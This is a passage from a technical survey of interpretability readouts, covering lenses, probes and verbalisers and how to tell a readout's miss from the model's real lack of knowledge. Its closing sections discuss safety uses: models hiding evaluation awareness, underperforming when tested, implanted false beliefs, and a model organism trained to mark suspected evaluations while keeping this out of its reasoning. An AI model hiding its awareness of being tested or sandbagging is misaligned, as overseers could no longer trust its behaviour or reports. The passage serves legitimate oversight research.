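$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The J-lens uses the average slope $\mathbb{E}[J]$ instead of the best-fitting slope. The two are equal if the states are Gaussian, but not in general. Suppose the state is a single number and the remaining layers cube it. If the number is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both slopes are 3. If it is nearly always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting slope is about 1, because cubing 1 or −1 leaves it unchanged.

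Any linear map also has a further error it can't avoid, because the remaining layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the target. They tested one model and describe the work as unfinished. Distance to the target isn't the whole explanation, since Ouro's lenses failed at the boundary between passes even where their overall accuracy was better than Qwen's.

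Fitting lenses with other targets, at matched distances, tests for all these problems. If the missing content then appears, the first lens caused the miss.

### The wrong layer or position

A lens can also miss a target because the researcher read the wrong layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. The first intermediate result, 21, reached rank 1 about 71% of the way through the network. The second, 42, did so about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. A researcher who read a single layer would probably record two of the three numbers as misses.

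Searching every layer and position with decoys, as described earlier, helps explain a miss in most of the network, but not in the noisy first third. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack the relevant concepts or hold them in a form that the J-lens can't read, so a miss there doesn't show whether the model or the readout failed.

### Targets with several tokens or several names

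Gurnee and colleagues measured how much worse the J-lens performs because it ranks only single tokens. They used 126 prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token intermediates and much worse on longer ones, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

Their remedy, the template lens, gives each word in a list its own direction. They had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word $w$ would naturally appear, then ran the model on them and averaged its states at the final position to get $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

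$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The direction separates contexts in which the model is about to say $w$ from contexts in which it isn't. The template lens worked about equally well at every word length. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced Tchaikovsky's direction with Beethoven's, the answer changed from Russian to German. The J-lens directions for the first tokens of the two names couldn't produce that change.

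A miss by the template lens also needs checking, because the lens has its own weaknesses. The researcher must choose the words in advance (Gurnee and colleagues used about 12,700), and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer. Even at the last layer, it put the model's next word in its top ten only 67% of the time.

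*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents a way to check where such a readout fails. The method, Concept Lens, has two stages. First, the model completes phrases from the prompt and from high-ranking first tokens in an existing lens, so "black" might lead to "black hole". Then the method derives a direction for each candidate phrase and compares it with the state under study. In tests of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts, the correct phrase reached the top ten on 23.1–61.9% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens.

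Then they added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand (the oracle-candidate test), and the rate rose to 80.2–98.8%. Most of the misses therefore happened because the first stage never proposed the phrase, not because the state failed to match it. A single score for the whole method would not have separated these two causes.

The test is limited because it works only when the researcher already knows the target, and it counts a phrase as found if the phrase reaches the top ten at any of the middle layers. The first stage also shows the model the prompt again, so a proposed phrase may come from rereading the prompt instead of from the state, and only the comparison in the second stage ties the phrase to the state.

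Gong and colleagues tested that comparison on words with a known answer. They took 500 single-token words, split each in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), derived a direction from the pieces, and looked for the closest match among the 500 original J-lens directions. The closest match was the correct word 98.0–99.8% of the time. Using only the first piece or averaging the two gave the correct word at most 66.8% of the time.

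A target can also appear under another name. On the boot riddle, "Italy" occupied 344 slots in Qwen and the Chinese word for Italy occupied another 102, so a scorer who accepted only the English word would have missed nearly a quarter of the combined slots.

### Too little data for a probe

A trained probe avoids the vocabulary problem, but it may fail for lack of labelled examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate the number needed with a bound from learning theory. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of the fitted probe differs from that of the best possible probe of the same kind by no more than

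$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $N$ is the number of different probes that the computer can represent. For states of 4,096 numbers, they calculate that 40,000 examples keep the difference below 0.05.

That calculation wrongly takes $N$ to be the number of values a weight can have, $2^{32}$, multiplied by the number of weights, 4,097. Any value of one weight can go with any value of another, so $N$ should be $2^{32}$ raised to the power 4,097. The formula then gives more than 70 million examples, which is far too many to be a useful guide. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, the sizes they recommend were enough to detect differences between probes with a statistical power above 0.8, but they are better treated as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

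A learning curve is a more direct test. The researcher fits the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and plots its accuracy on held-out examples. If the curve is still rising, a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. If it has flattened, the researcher can train the same kind of probe, on the same number of examples, to predict a property that the layer is known to encode. The low score on the original target doesn't mean much unless this second probe succeeds.

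### Content that the model holds but isn't using

Wang and Reid's claim that the J-lens can't show idle content is too strong. In one trial of Gurnee and colleagues' copying task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers, although oranges had no bearing on the next token. Wang and Reid's own results are also evidence against the claim. When they told Ouro to focus on a topic during an unrelated task, the topic reached the lens's top five 77% of the time, compared with 39% without the instruction.

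Because the J-lens averages influence over many texts, it can detect a concept in a form that usually affects what the model says, even if the concept has no effect at that moment. The blind spot is therefore narrower than Wang and Reid suggest, and their null result may have a simpler cause. Asking the three models to bring a concept to mind did not change the lens's readout at all, so perhaps they didn't do it, which would make the null result a capability floor.

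The J-lens can also miss content that the model is using, as in the adjective case. In a similar experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the line length instead, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same text. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties inside the model, this answer changed to 65, but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks.

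Asking the model about a passage afterwards can't settle whether it held the content while reading, because it may go back to the text and work out the answer when asked. The states recorded during the passage can't depend on a question that comes later, so a probe that recovers the line width from them, and passes its controls, shows that the information was there before the question.

### A diagnostic order

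These tests are listed below from least to most demanding, and some make others unnecessary. Various researchers have used the individual tests, but no published study prescribes this order.

| Step | Result that points to the model | Result that points to the readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the final question | The answer is wrong, so the model may lack the target | The answer is correct, so the target was probably available |
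| 2. Ask for each step alone | The model can't produce the target in any wording tried: a capability floor, and the search can stop | The model can produce the target |
| 3. Run a positive control with the same lens | The lens finds the control target, so the miss is some evidence of absence | The lens misses the control target, so the miss shows nothing about the model |
| 4. Try other layers, positions and lens targets | The target does no better than decoys everywhere | The target appears, so the first set-up was wrong |
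| 5. Train a probe, with a text-only floor and control tasks | The probe has enough data and still does no better than its controls | The probe recovers the target, so the information is there in a form that the lens doesn't show |
| 6. Intervene | Supplying the target corrects the answer, so it was missing or too weak | Removing the direction that the probe found spoils a correct answer, so the model was using it |

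Neither result at step 1 is conclusive, because a model can answer correctly by a shortcut, or find the country but still fail on the currency.

The positive control in step 3 should resemble the original case as closely as possible, with the same model, layers and kind of target. A prompt that contains the word "Italy" is too easy, because the lens may just be picking up the word from the input. A better control is a different question that depends on Italy without naming it and that the model answers correctly.

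How much a miss proves depends on how often the lens succeeds on such controls. If it finds the target in a share $s$ of the controls and finds decoys in a share $f$ of cases, a miss multiplies the odds that the target is absent by

$$\frac{1 - f}{1 - s}$$

With $f = 0.05$, a miss by a lens that succeeds on 90% of controls multiplies the odds of absence by 9.5. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of absence rises to about 90%. For a lens that succeeds on half the controls, the factor is 1.9 and the probability rises to only about 66%.

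Another useful check is whether the lens no longer finds the content when it really disappears. Huginn receives a fresh copy of the encoded prompt at every repetition. Wang and Reid stopped supplying it from the eighth repetition onwards, and the median rank of the answer in the lens went from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. This also destroyed the model's own answers, so the lens was correct to show that the content was gone.

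An intervention that has no effect needs the same scrutiny as a lens that doesn't show the target. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction during Ouro's second pass, the model kept all 42 of its correct answers, but when they removed ten directions there, it kept only 6. The later passes can apparently rebuild a single missing direction but not ten, so the first result alone doesn't show that the second pass is unimportant.

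Inserted content can fade in the same way. Swapping a concept in the second pass alone changed 21% of Ouro's answers, while repeating the swap in every later pass changed 38%. In the failed cases, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of the second pass to 44 at the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place.

### The order applied to the riddle

For Huginn, three of the six steps are missing and one is incomplete:

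| Step | Huginn on the boot riddle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Final question | Wrong: it answered the euro | Run |
| 2. Each step alone | | **Not run** |
| 3. Positive control | The lens found "Tokyo" on another prompt, but there was no control for Italy | Partly run |
| 4. Other layers, positions and targets | Italy was nearly absent from all layers, with a lens target at every repetition and two ways of counting | Run |
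| 5. Trained probe | | **Not run** |
| 6. Intervention | Swaps changed 5 of 90 answers on a set of two-step prompts, with no separate result for this riddle | **Not run for the riddle** |

Huginn most likely didn't compute the country when it answered. The search over layers and lens targets was thorough, so a badly placed lens is an unlikely explanation. The "Tokyo" control is weaker than it looks, because Tokyo is the answer to its prompt, and answers are often easier to read with a lens than intermediate results.

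Step 2 would show whether Huginn lacks the fact about Italy or has it and didn't use it. If Huginn also answers "the euro" when asked for Italy's currency before 2002, it would have got the riddle wrong even if it had identified the country. Step 6 would test the cause inside the model by adding Italy's direction. If Huginn then answered "the lira", the missing country would be the cause of the error. If the answer stayed the same, the cause could be the currency step or a weak intervention. Interventions on Huginn succeeded only 5 times in 90, so a failed one would be weak evidence about the cause.

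The punctuation that Ouro's first lens produced is much easier to diagnose. Ouro answered the currency question correctly, and lenses with nearer targets found Italy in Ouro's second pass, so steps 1 and 4 are enough to trace the miss to the readout.

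## Can a readout recover what the model fails to say?

Conditional recovery leaves out every target the model can't produce. For some of those targets, a readout such as a probe or lens still finds the right answer in the model's internal state. The model may have knowledge that it doesn't express. But the readout may also have been right by chance, learned the answer in its own training, or picked up information that never affects what the model writes.

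### Wrong answers with the right one still readable

Ruscio and Thompson searched for such cases among factual errors. They used questions from PopQA, a benchmark built from triples of subject, relation and object, such as a book, "author" and the writer's name. They asked 500 questions of each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the models answered 13.8–28.0% correctly. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer wasn't the model's top content token, which gave 358 to 426 failures per model.

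For each failure, they took the best log-probability that the target and each of up to eight decoys reached anywhere in the middle layers (40–90% of the way through the network). The decoys were the first tokens of answers to other questions with the same relation, so a city was compared with other cities. A target counted as readable if it scored higher than every decoy. This is less demanding than pass@10, because a target can beat eight decoys and still rank thousands of places down the list.

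They used three readers: the logit lens, a method related to the tuned lens that predicts the model's final vector from an earlier one, and a probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from decoys.

| Reader | Failures with a readable target, lowest to highest of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| All three at once | 9.8–16.0% |
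| Control probe, trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

The control probe was trained on the same questions and candidates, but with a random candidate marked as correct. Its rate is close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates, the target and its eight decoys. That figure is also a rough baseline for the two lenses, which have no trained control.

The guessing correction for multiple choice gives a rough estimate of the share of failures that contain a real signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained probe flagged 30.2% of failures and the control flagged 12.6%, which gives (0.302 − 0.126) / (1 − 0.126), or about 20%. Across the eight models, the estimate ranges from 16% to 23%.

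Even this may be too high, because some of the "failures" are correct answers under another name. For Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 358 began with the first token of a different accepted answer. The logit lens found 129 readable failures in that model, up to 24 of which could be of this kind. The decoys also don't control for clues in the subject's name. If a question asks where someone with a Polish surname was born, "Warsaw" may score higher than "Lima" and "Osaka" even if the model has no information about the person.

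The logit lens and the tuned reader also often flag different failures as readable. Of the items that either flagged, both flagged only 36–59%, depending on the model. Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat readability as a fact about a target and a named reader, and warn against interpreting it as a belief.

### Why the model selects another token

Ruscio and Thompson explain the errors with the selection margin between the target and its strongest competitor, which was −1.1 in the Canberra example. A token's score has two factors:

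$$z_a = \pi_a \lVert W_a \rVert, \qquad \pi_a = \langle h, u_a \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's final normalised vector, $W_a$ is the target token's row in the output layer, and $u_a$ is the same row rescaled to length 1. The row's length $\lVert W_a \rVert$ is fixed, so the prompt can affect the score only through $\pi_a$, the extent to which the final vector points in the target's direction. Ruscio and Thompson call this the answer's support. A trace of "Canberra" in the middle layers can be strong enough to outscore eight decoys even when the final vector has too little support for the model to give that answer.

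To test this account, they raised the support in each failed case to a level $T$, the median for the model's own correct answers:

$$h' = h + (T - \pi_a)\,u_a$$

The edit also moves the competitor's score, because the two tokens' rows overlap. Suppose it raises " Canberra" by 4 points, from 16.1 to 20.1. If the overlap adds 1 point to " Sydney", which started at 17.2, " Canberra" ends up ahead by 20.1 to 18.2. If the overlap adds 3.2 points, " Sydney" reaches 20.4 and stays ahead. The geometry determines the result, so one can calculate before the edit which failures the edit can't repair. These made up 7.3–16.4% of failures.

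| Change to the final vector | Failures in which the target becomes the top content token |
|---|---|
| Set the answer's support to its typical level in correct answers | 83.0–92.2% |
| Set the competitor's support to its typical level in correct answers | 2.6–7.6% |
| Remove the direction associated with common tokens | 1.7–5.4% |
| Push equally far in a random direction | 0.0–0.6% |

The third row tests whether failures occur because frequent tokens outscore rarer ones. In 67–82% of failures, the competitor already outscored the target under the final vector averaged over all 500 questions, and scores under this average vector correlated with token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57. But removing the frequency direction fixed few errors, so the target also lacks support specific to the question.

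The edit behind the 83–92% in the first row uses the correct answer, and a large enough push towards almost any token would make it the top choice. The figure is therefore not the share of errors in which the model knew the answer. If the edit released a stored answer, it should work best where a readout had found that answer. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure that the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five.

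### One right token, mostly wrong answers

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit while the models wrote their replies. The right first token appeared in 82.7–92.5% of the failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5–38.0%.

The edit changes one vector, at the first step. The model computes the second token from a new state that includes the supplied token but none of the added support. In the invented example of the novelist Ottoline Marsk, whose surname splits into "Mar" and "sk", a model given "Mar" still has to produce "sk". If it doesn't associate the novel with her, it may complete "Mar" as "Margaret Atwood". Even a correct continuation is only weak evidence of knowledge, because the model was given the first token.

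During the edited step, the models could choose only content tokens, and this restriction might have corrected some answers by itself. Ruscio and Thompson tested the restriction alone on five Qwen3 models, and 1.5–5.0% of the failures ended in a correct full answer, compared with 20.7–37.1% when they also applied the edit.

Better evidence of unexpressed knowledge comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. The target answer became the top choice in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the state came from a different question. The model demonstrably has the fact in these cases. But it can also produce the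 target answer by the standards of the section on measuring ability, so these questions count as ones it can answer.

### A verdict lost at the last step

Questions with one-token answers avoid the problem of unfinished names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a logic task in which the model reads numbered premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and each of the others differs from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

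Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 0.500. The output margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887, and the probe had an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, and 0.5 means no discrimination.

The step from 0.500 to 0.887 is due to a bad threshold. The model's margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all of them were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A valid conclusion with a margin of 4 and an invalid one with a margin of 2 would therefore both get YES. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers chose the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, in rotation. Putting four worked examples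 in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.9%. The examples brought the average margin to the threshold and mostly preserved the order of the items.

No choice of cut-off can close the gap between 0.887 and 0.964. The output layer compares YES with NO along one fixed direction, and in the 0.6B model that direction separates valid from invalid conclusions only 75% as well as the probe's direction. The remaining information is in the internal state but doesn't reach the margin between YES and NO.

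| Written answer | Output margin | Probe | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | High | High | Miscalibration: the ranking is right and the threshold is wrong | Shift the threshold |
| Chance | Chance | High | Misalignment: the output layer reads the wrong direction | Access to the internal state |
| Chance | Low | Low | Absence: no linear probe finds a verdict | None from this method |

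The 0.6B model had mostly the first fault and a little of the second. The second nearly disappeared in larger models, and at 8B the probe led the margin by only 0.008. The 8B model had a different problem. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it said neither YES nor NO. Its free-form accuracy was 84.8%, lower than the 4B model's 93.2%, but rose to 94.3% when it had to choose one of the two words.

The study also tests whether the comparison finds hidden knowledge where none exists. In a second task, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about the ant's final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the claim alone doesn't show whether it is true. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the study counts as absence of knowledge. On paths of two or three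 moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704, so the model probably works out part of the answer and expresses only some of that part in its output.

The logic task has no such protection. Probes scored 0.817 when the model read only the conclusions and 0.962 when it also read the premises. Much of the signal therefore reflects how plausible the conclusion is, not whether the argument is valid. When the invalid conclusion used the same words but swapped the roles of two participants, the score fell to 0.592 without premises but only to 0.915 with them. This is the best evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises.

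### The same pattern with three labels

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a larger loss in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The models had to label logical statements as true, false or unknown. Scoring such a task usually means picking the candidate answer with the highest total log-probability. By this method, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 test items. The table gives accuracy on items with unfamiliar vocabulary, where chance is 0.333.

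| Measure | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full answer string | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Scores of the label tokens only | 0.333 | 0.561 | 0.574 |
| Full string, after adding a fixed amount to two labels' scores | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.602 |
| Probe at the same position | 0.661 | 0.774 | 0.830 |

The third row comes from a two-number correction that Yan and colleagues fitted without the correct labels, assuming only that the three labels are equally common. On one item whose correct label was "true", the model's total was −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to every "true" total raised this one to −2.64, which made "true" the highest-scoring label. As few as 25 unlabelled items were enough to fit the correction.

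A correction could look successful just by spreading its answers evenly across the labels. To test for this, Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected predictions among the items, which preserves the number of each label. They also repeated the test on items that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong. On those items in ProofWriter, a benchmark of proofs in ordinary English, accuracy was higher for the corrected predictions than for the shuffled ones, by 0.287 for the 4B model and 0.305 for the 9B model. Probes trained on random labels performed at chance.

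The correction doesn't help every model. The accuracy of Pythia-12B, an older open model, went from 0.343 to 0.335. In the 2B Qwen3.5 model, the correction recovered very little even though the probe reached 0.661. Either that model's output layer reads the wrong direction, or the probe learned part of the task from its labelled examples.

### Readouts that bring their own knowledge

A probe can learn things from its training labels that the model doesn't represent. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' written judgments of search results with probes trained on human judgments. It scores both by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human assessors and 1 for perfect agreement. On the binary question of whether a passage was relevant at all, the probe for Aya-Expanse-8B scored 0.379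 and the model's own judgments scored 0.241. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model's judgments scored higher, at 0.381 compared with 0.354 for the probe.

Bernardelle and colleagues kept all the passages for a search query in the same data split and chose the layer on validation queries, so repeated queries or a lucky choice of layer didn't inflate the probes' scores. But the probes learned how often the human assessors give each grade. Aya gave the top grade to 37.0% of passages, and the humans gave it to 5.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's grades were the closest to the human distribution, and it is the model whose probe had no advantage. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from correcting a bad threshold. The comparison doesn't include an output margin, which would show how large that part is.

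A probe can also succeed by detecting features of the model's written answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a test of whether probes can predict the correctness of conclusions that models wrote themselves. For the 4B model, the probes scored 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.837 under a lenient one, while ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, scored 0.947 and 0.970. These models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without access to the internal state.

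Readouts that answer in sentences contain far more knowledge of their own. A verbaliser is a second language model that receives internal vectors from the model under study (the target model) and answers questions about them. If the target model gives the euro as Italy's currency before 2002 and the verbaliser reports the lira, that answer may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two existing methods. Patchscopes inserts a single internal vector into the verbaliser's own processing. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about all the vectors from one layer. Each test item has a form like "United States, currency, dollar", where the last part is the target. As a baseline, the verbaliser without LIT training answered from the original text,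 without access to the target model's internal state.

| Average accuracy over six relations | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no internal vectors | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, even though the scoring favoured Patchscopes. Patchscopes produced one output for each verbaliser layer that received the vector, and an item counted as correct if any of these outputs contained the answer.

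Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the internal vectors and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. When the reconstruction used all the vectors from a layer, the language model's answers were about as accurate as the verbaliser's. A verbaliser could thus succeed by recovering the question and answering it from its own memory, without using the target model's knowledge. In a further controlled experiment, the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge instead of the target model's.

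This objection applies to some readouts more than others. The logit lens has no trained parameters of its own, and the J-lens has only an average of the model's sensitivities, so neither can supply the fact that Italy used the lira. A linear probe can learn label frequencies and simple associations from its examples. Control tasks and a text-only floor measure how much it gains from them. A verbaliser needs a harder test, using facts that it has learned and the target model demonstrably hasn't. If it outputs those facts when it reads the target model's states, they come from the verbaliser.

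### Information that the model doesn't use

By the data-processing argument, the internal state can contain more information about the target than the output does. A readout can therefore correctly recover information from the state, without adding any of its own, even if that information has no influence on the model's answer. An intervention can test whether it has any influence.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* compares two readouts in this way. Its prompts contain false premises, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, accepted the false premise in 29 of 125 prompts. The J-lens had the true name in its top ten in 25 of those cases, and the logit lens in 21. A linear probe trained to separate true from false premises detected 14 to 18 of the 29, depending on the layer, but also wrongly flagged 4 or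 5 of 20 prompts with true premises.

The researchers then removed the J-lens direction of the false name from 11 layers while the model wrote its reply. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers. Removing a random direction corrected none, and neither did removing the probe's direction from the same layers, even though the probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy at its best layer. So a readout can be accurate without identifying the information that controls the answer.

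The evidence is limited. Of the 25 prompts, 18 use the same kind of planted falsehood, and removing the false name made 3 answers worse. The probe worked best at layer 10, but the intervention covered layers 19 to 29, so an earlier intervention might have had more effect. The lens result of 25 out of 29 also has no decoy rate, so some of the hits may be mere association.

The readable traces in Ruscio and Thompson's experiments seem to influence the output. Removing the target's direction at the layer where the logit lens found it most strongly lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while removing a random direction of the same size changed it by less than 0.1. They call this result provisional because the software may have matched some repeated questions to the wrong records. Five Qwen3 models, tested with corrected matching, showed a similar drop of 1.6 to 3.8 points. In these errors,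 the model uses the correct answer, but too weakly to choose it as the output.

### Does conditioning on ability hide the interesting cases?

Many people want readouts because a model might not say everything it represents. A score restricted to targets the model can produce excludes all such cases.

The logic task strengthens this objection. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so the items it judged correctly are the 600 valid conclusions. A useless readout that calls every conclusion valid would have a conditional recovery of 100% on them. When a model favours one answer, restricting a yes-or-no test to the items it got right removes the contrast that the test depends on. For such tasks, the AUC over all items is a better score, with the output margin as the ceiling.

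For other tasks, a study can answer the objection by reporting both groups. Alongside conditional recovery, it can give the rate at which the readout recovers targets the model can't produce, and the rate the same procedure achieves by chance. In the invented comparison of two models, the lens recovered 6 of the 80 targets that model A couldn't produce and 8 of the 40 that model B couldn't. If decoys, searched over the same layers, reached the top ten for 5 of the 80 items and 3 of the 40, model A shows no sign of hidden knowledge. Model B's rate is 20% against 7.5% for decoys, but with 40 items the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points.

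The right baseline depends on the readout. For a lens, it is the decoy rate. For a trained probe, it is the rate of the same probe trained on random labels, as in Ruscio and Thompson's comparison of 30.2% against 12.6%. For a verbaliser, it is the accuracy from the text alone.

On yes-or-no questions, the items that the model gets right and the readout gets wrong also matter. Qwen3-4B misjudged 82 of the 1,200 conclusions, and the probe judged 52 of those (63.4%) correctly. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right. The probe's net gain was therefore about 22 items.

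The probe's 63.4% is uncertain because it is based on only 82 errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 73%, and the lower end is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

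## What does it mean when a readout finds no sign of a belief or intention?

Safety researchers would like to use readouts to detect what a model does not say, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. They can check a factual readout against the model's own answer, but for beliefs and intentions that answer may be missing or unreliable, so an empty readout is less reassuring than it looks. Asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test changes the input and may make it suspect one. A model trained to claim a belief will claim it whatever its internal state. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, which lowers its measured capability ceiling.

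A model that doesn't mention a belief unprompted may still report it when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

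The value of an empty readout depends on what the researcher has already shown:

| Shown beforehand | What an empty readout supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about the model |
| The model has the concept, because it answers direct questions about it | Very little, because the readout may never detect this concept |
| The readout detects the concept in a related model | Weak evidence of absence, because training may have changed how this model represents it |
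| The readout detects the concept in this model, in similar situations and at a known rate | Evidence that the concept isn't active on this input, as strong as the detection rate allows |

Even the last row does not cover the idle content that Wang and Reid warn the J-lens can miss. Reaching that row requires positive controls, and researchers usually have to create those for beliefs by training a model.

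### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a model that believes whatever fact a tester gives it. An existing method trains a model on thousands of invented articles that treat one false fact as true, so each new fact requires training a new model. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on articles about many facts, and before each article they put its fact in a tag in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message.

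They then put new false facts in the tag, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of replies. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86%.

A model can act on a fact without believing it, so they also looked for signs of disbelief. At each layer, they counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts over layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the fact:

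| Model | Fact it has read | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained on the tag | True, in the tag | 0.010 |
| Trained on the tag | False, in the tag | 0.013 |

The second and fourth rows are positive controls, which show that the lens detects disbelief in the original model and still does after a similar kind of training. But neither control uses the model that produced the null result. To run a control on that model, Sutradhar and Roger placed a separate set of false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model's counts were 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it, while the tag-trained models' counts were at most 0.01 with it and 0.31 to 0.34 without it.

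The lens still detects some disbelief in the trained models, but at less than a fifth of the original level. Either the training made them more willing to accept anything in a system prompt, or it made their disbelief harder for the lens to detect. A poorly fitted lens probably isn't the cause, because refitting it on each trained model didn't change the results.

Asking the trained models directly whether the untagged statements are true would help separate these explanations. If they reject the statements as often as the original model does, the lens has lost most of its sensitivity. In the closest test in the paper, models were asked whether named things are real or fictional. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the tag-trained model scored 0.842, compared with 0.938 for the original. The tag-trained model can still make such distinctions when asked, but the lens was tested on different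 items.

Another check compares the lens with how the model behaves when a simulated user tells it twice that the fact is wrong. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the tag-trained model did so in 47%. If the falsity count measured disbelief, it should be higher for facts that the model doesn't defend, but the correlation between the count and the model's defence of a fact was only +0.03. The model may give way out of deference to the user, or it may have doubts that the lens doesn't detect.

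After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model held on to the fact in 55% of conversations and the correlation became −0.37, so small differences in the count are somewhat informative in that model. But this stage rewarded replies for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, which is the behaviour the main test measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against the measure makes it harder to trust.

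The null result may also occur because the model treats the tagged fact as a premise to go along with, in which case we would not expect it to move towards saying "false". The English word list includes nothing like "fictional" or "hypothetical", so the count could miss this. Recounting with such words would be an easy test.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the trained model doesn't flag a tagged fact as false in the way the original does. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes a fact. Facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a real deployment, matter most in a safety test, but Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes these, because they measured only behaviour for them.

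### A model built with a known answer

A model organism is a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can test methods on it. Donnelly and colleagues built one that signals when it thinks a prompt is an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional "X100" family of models, whose members add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed mentions of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its replies.

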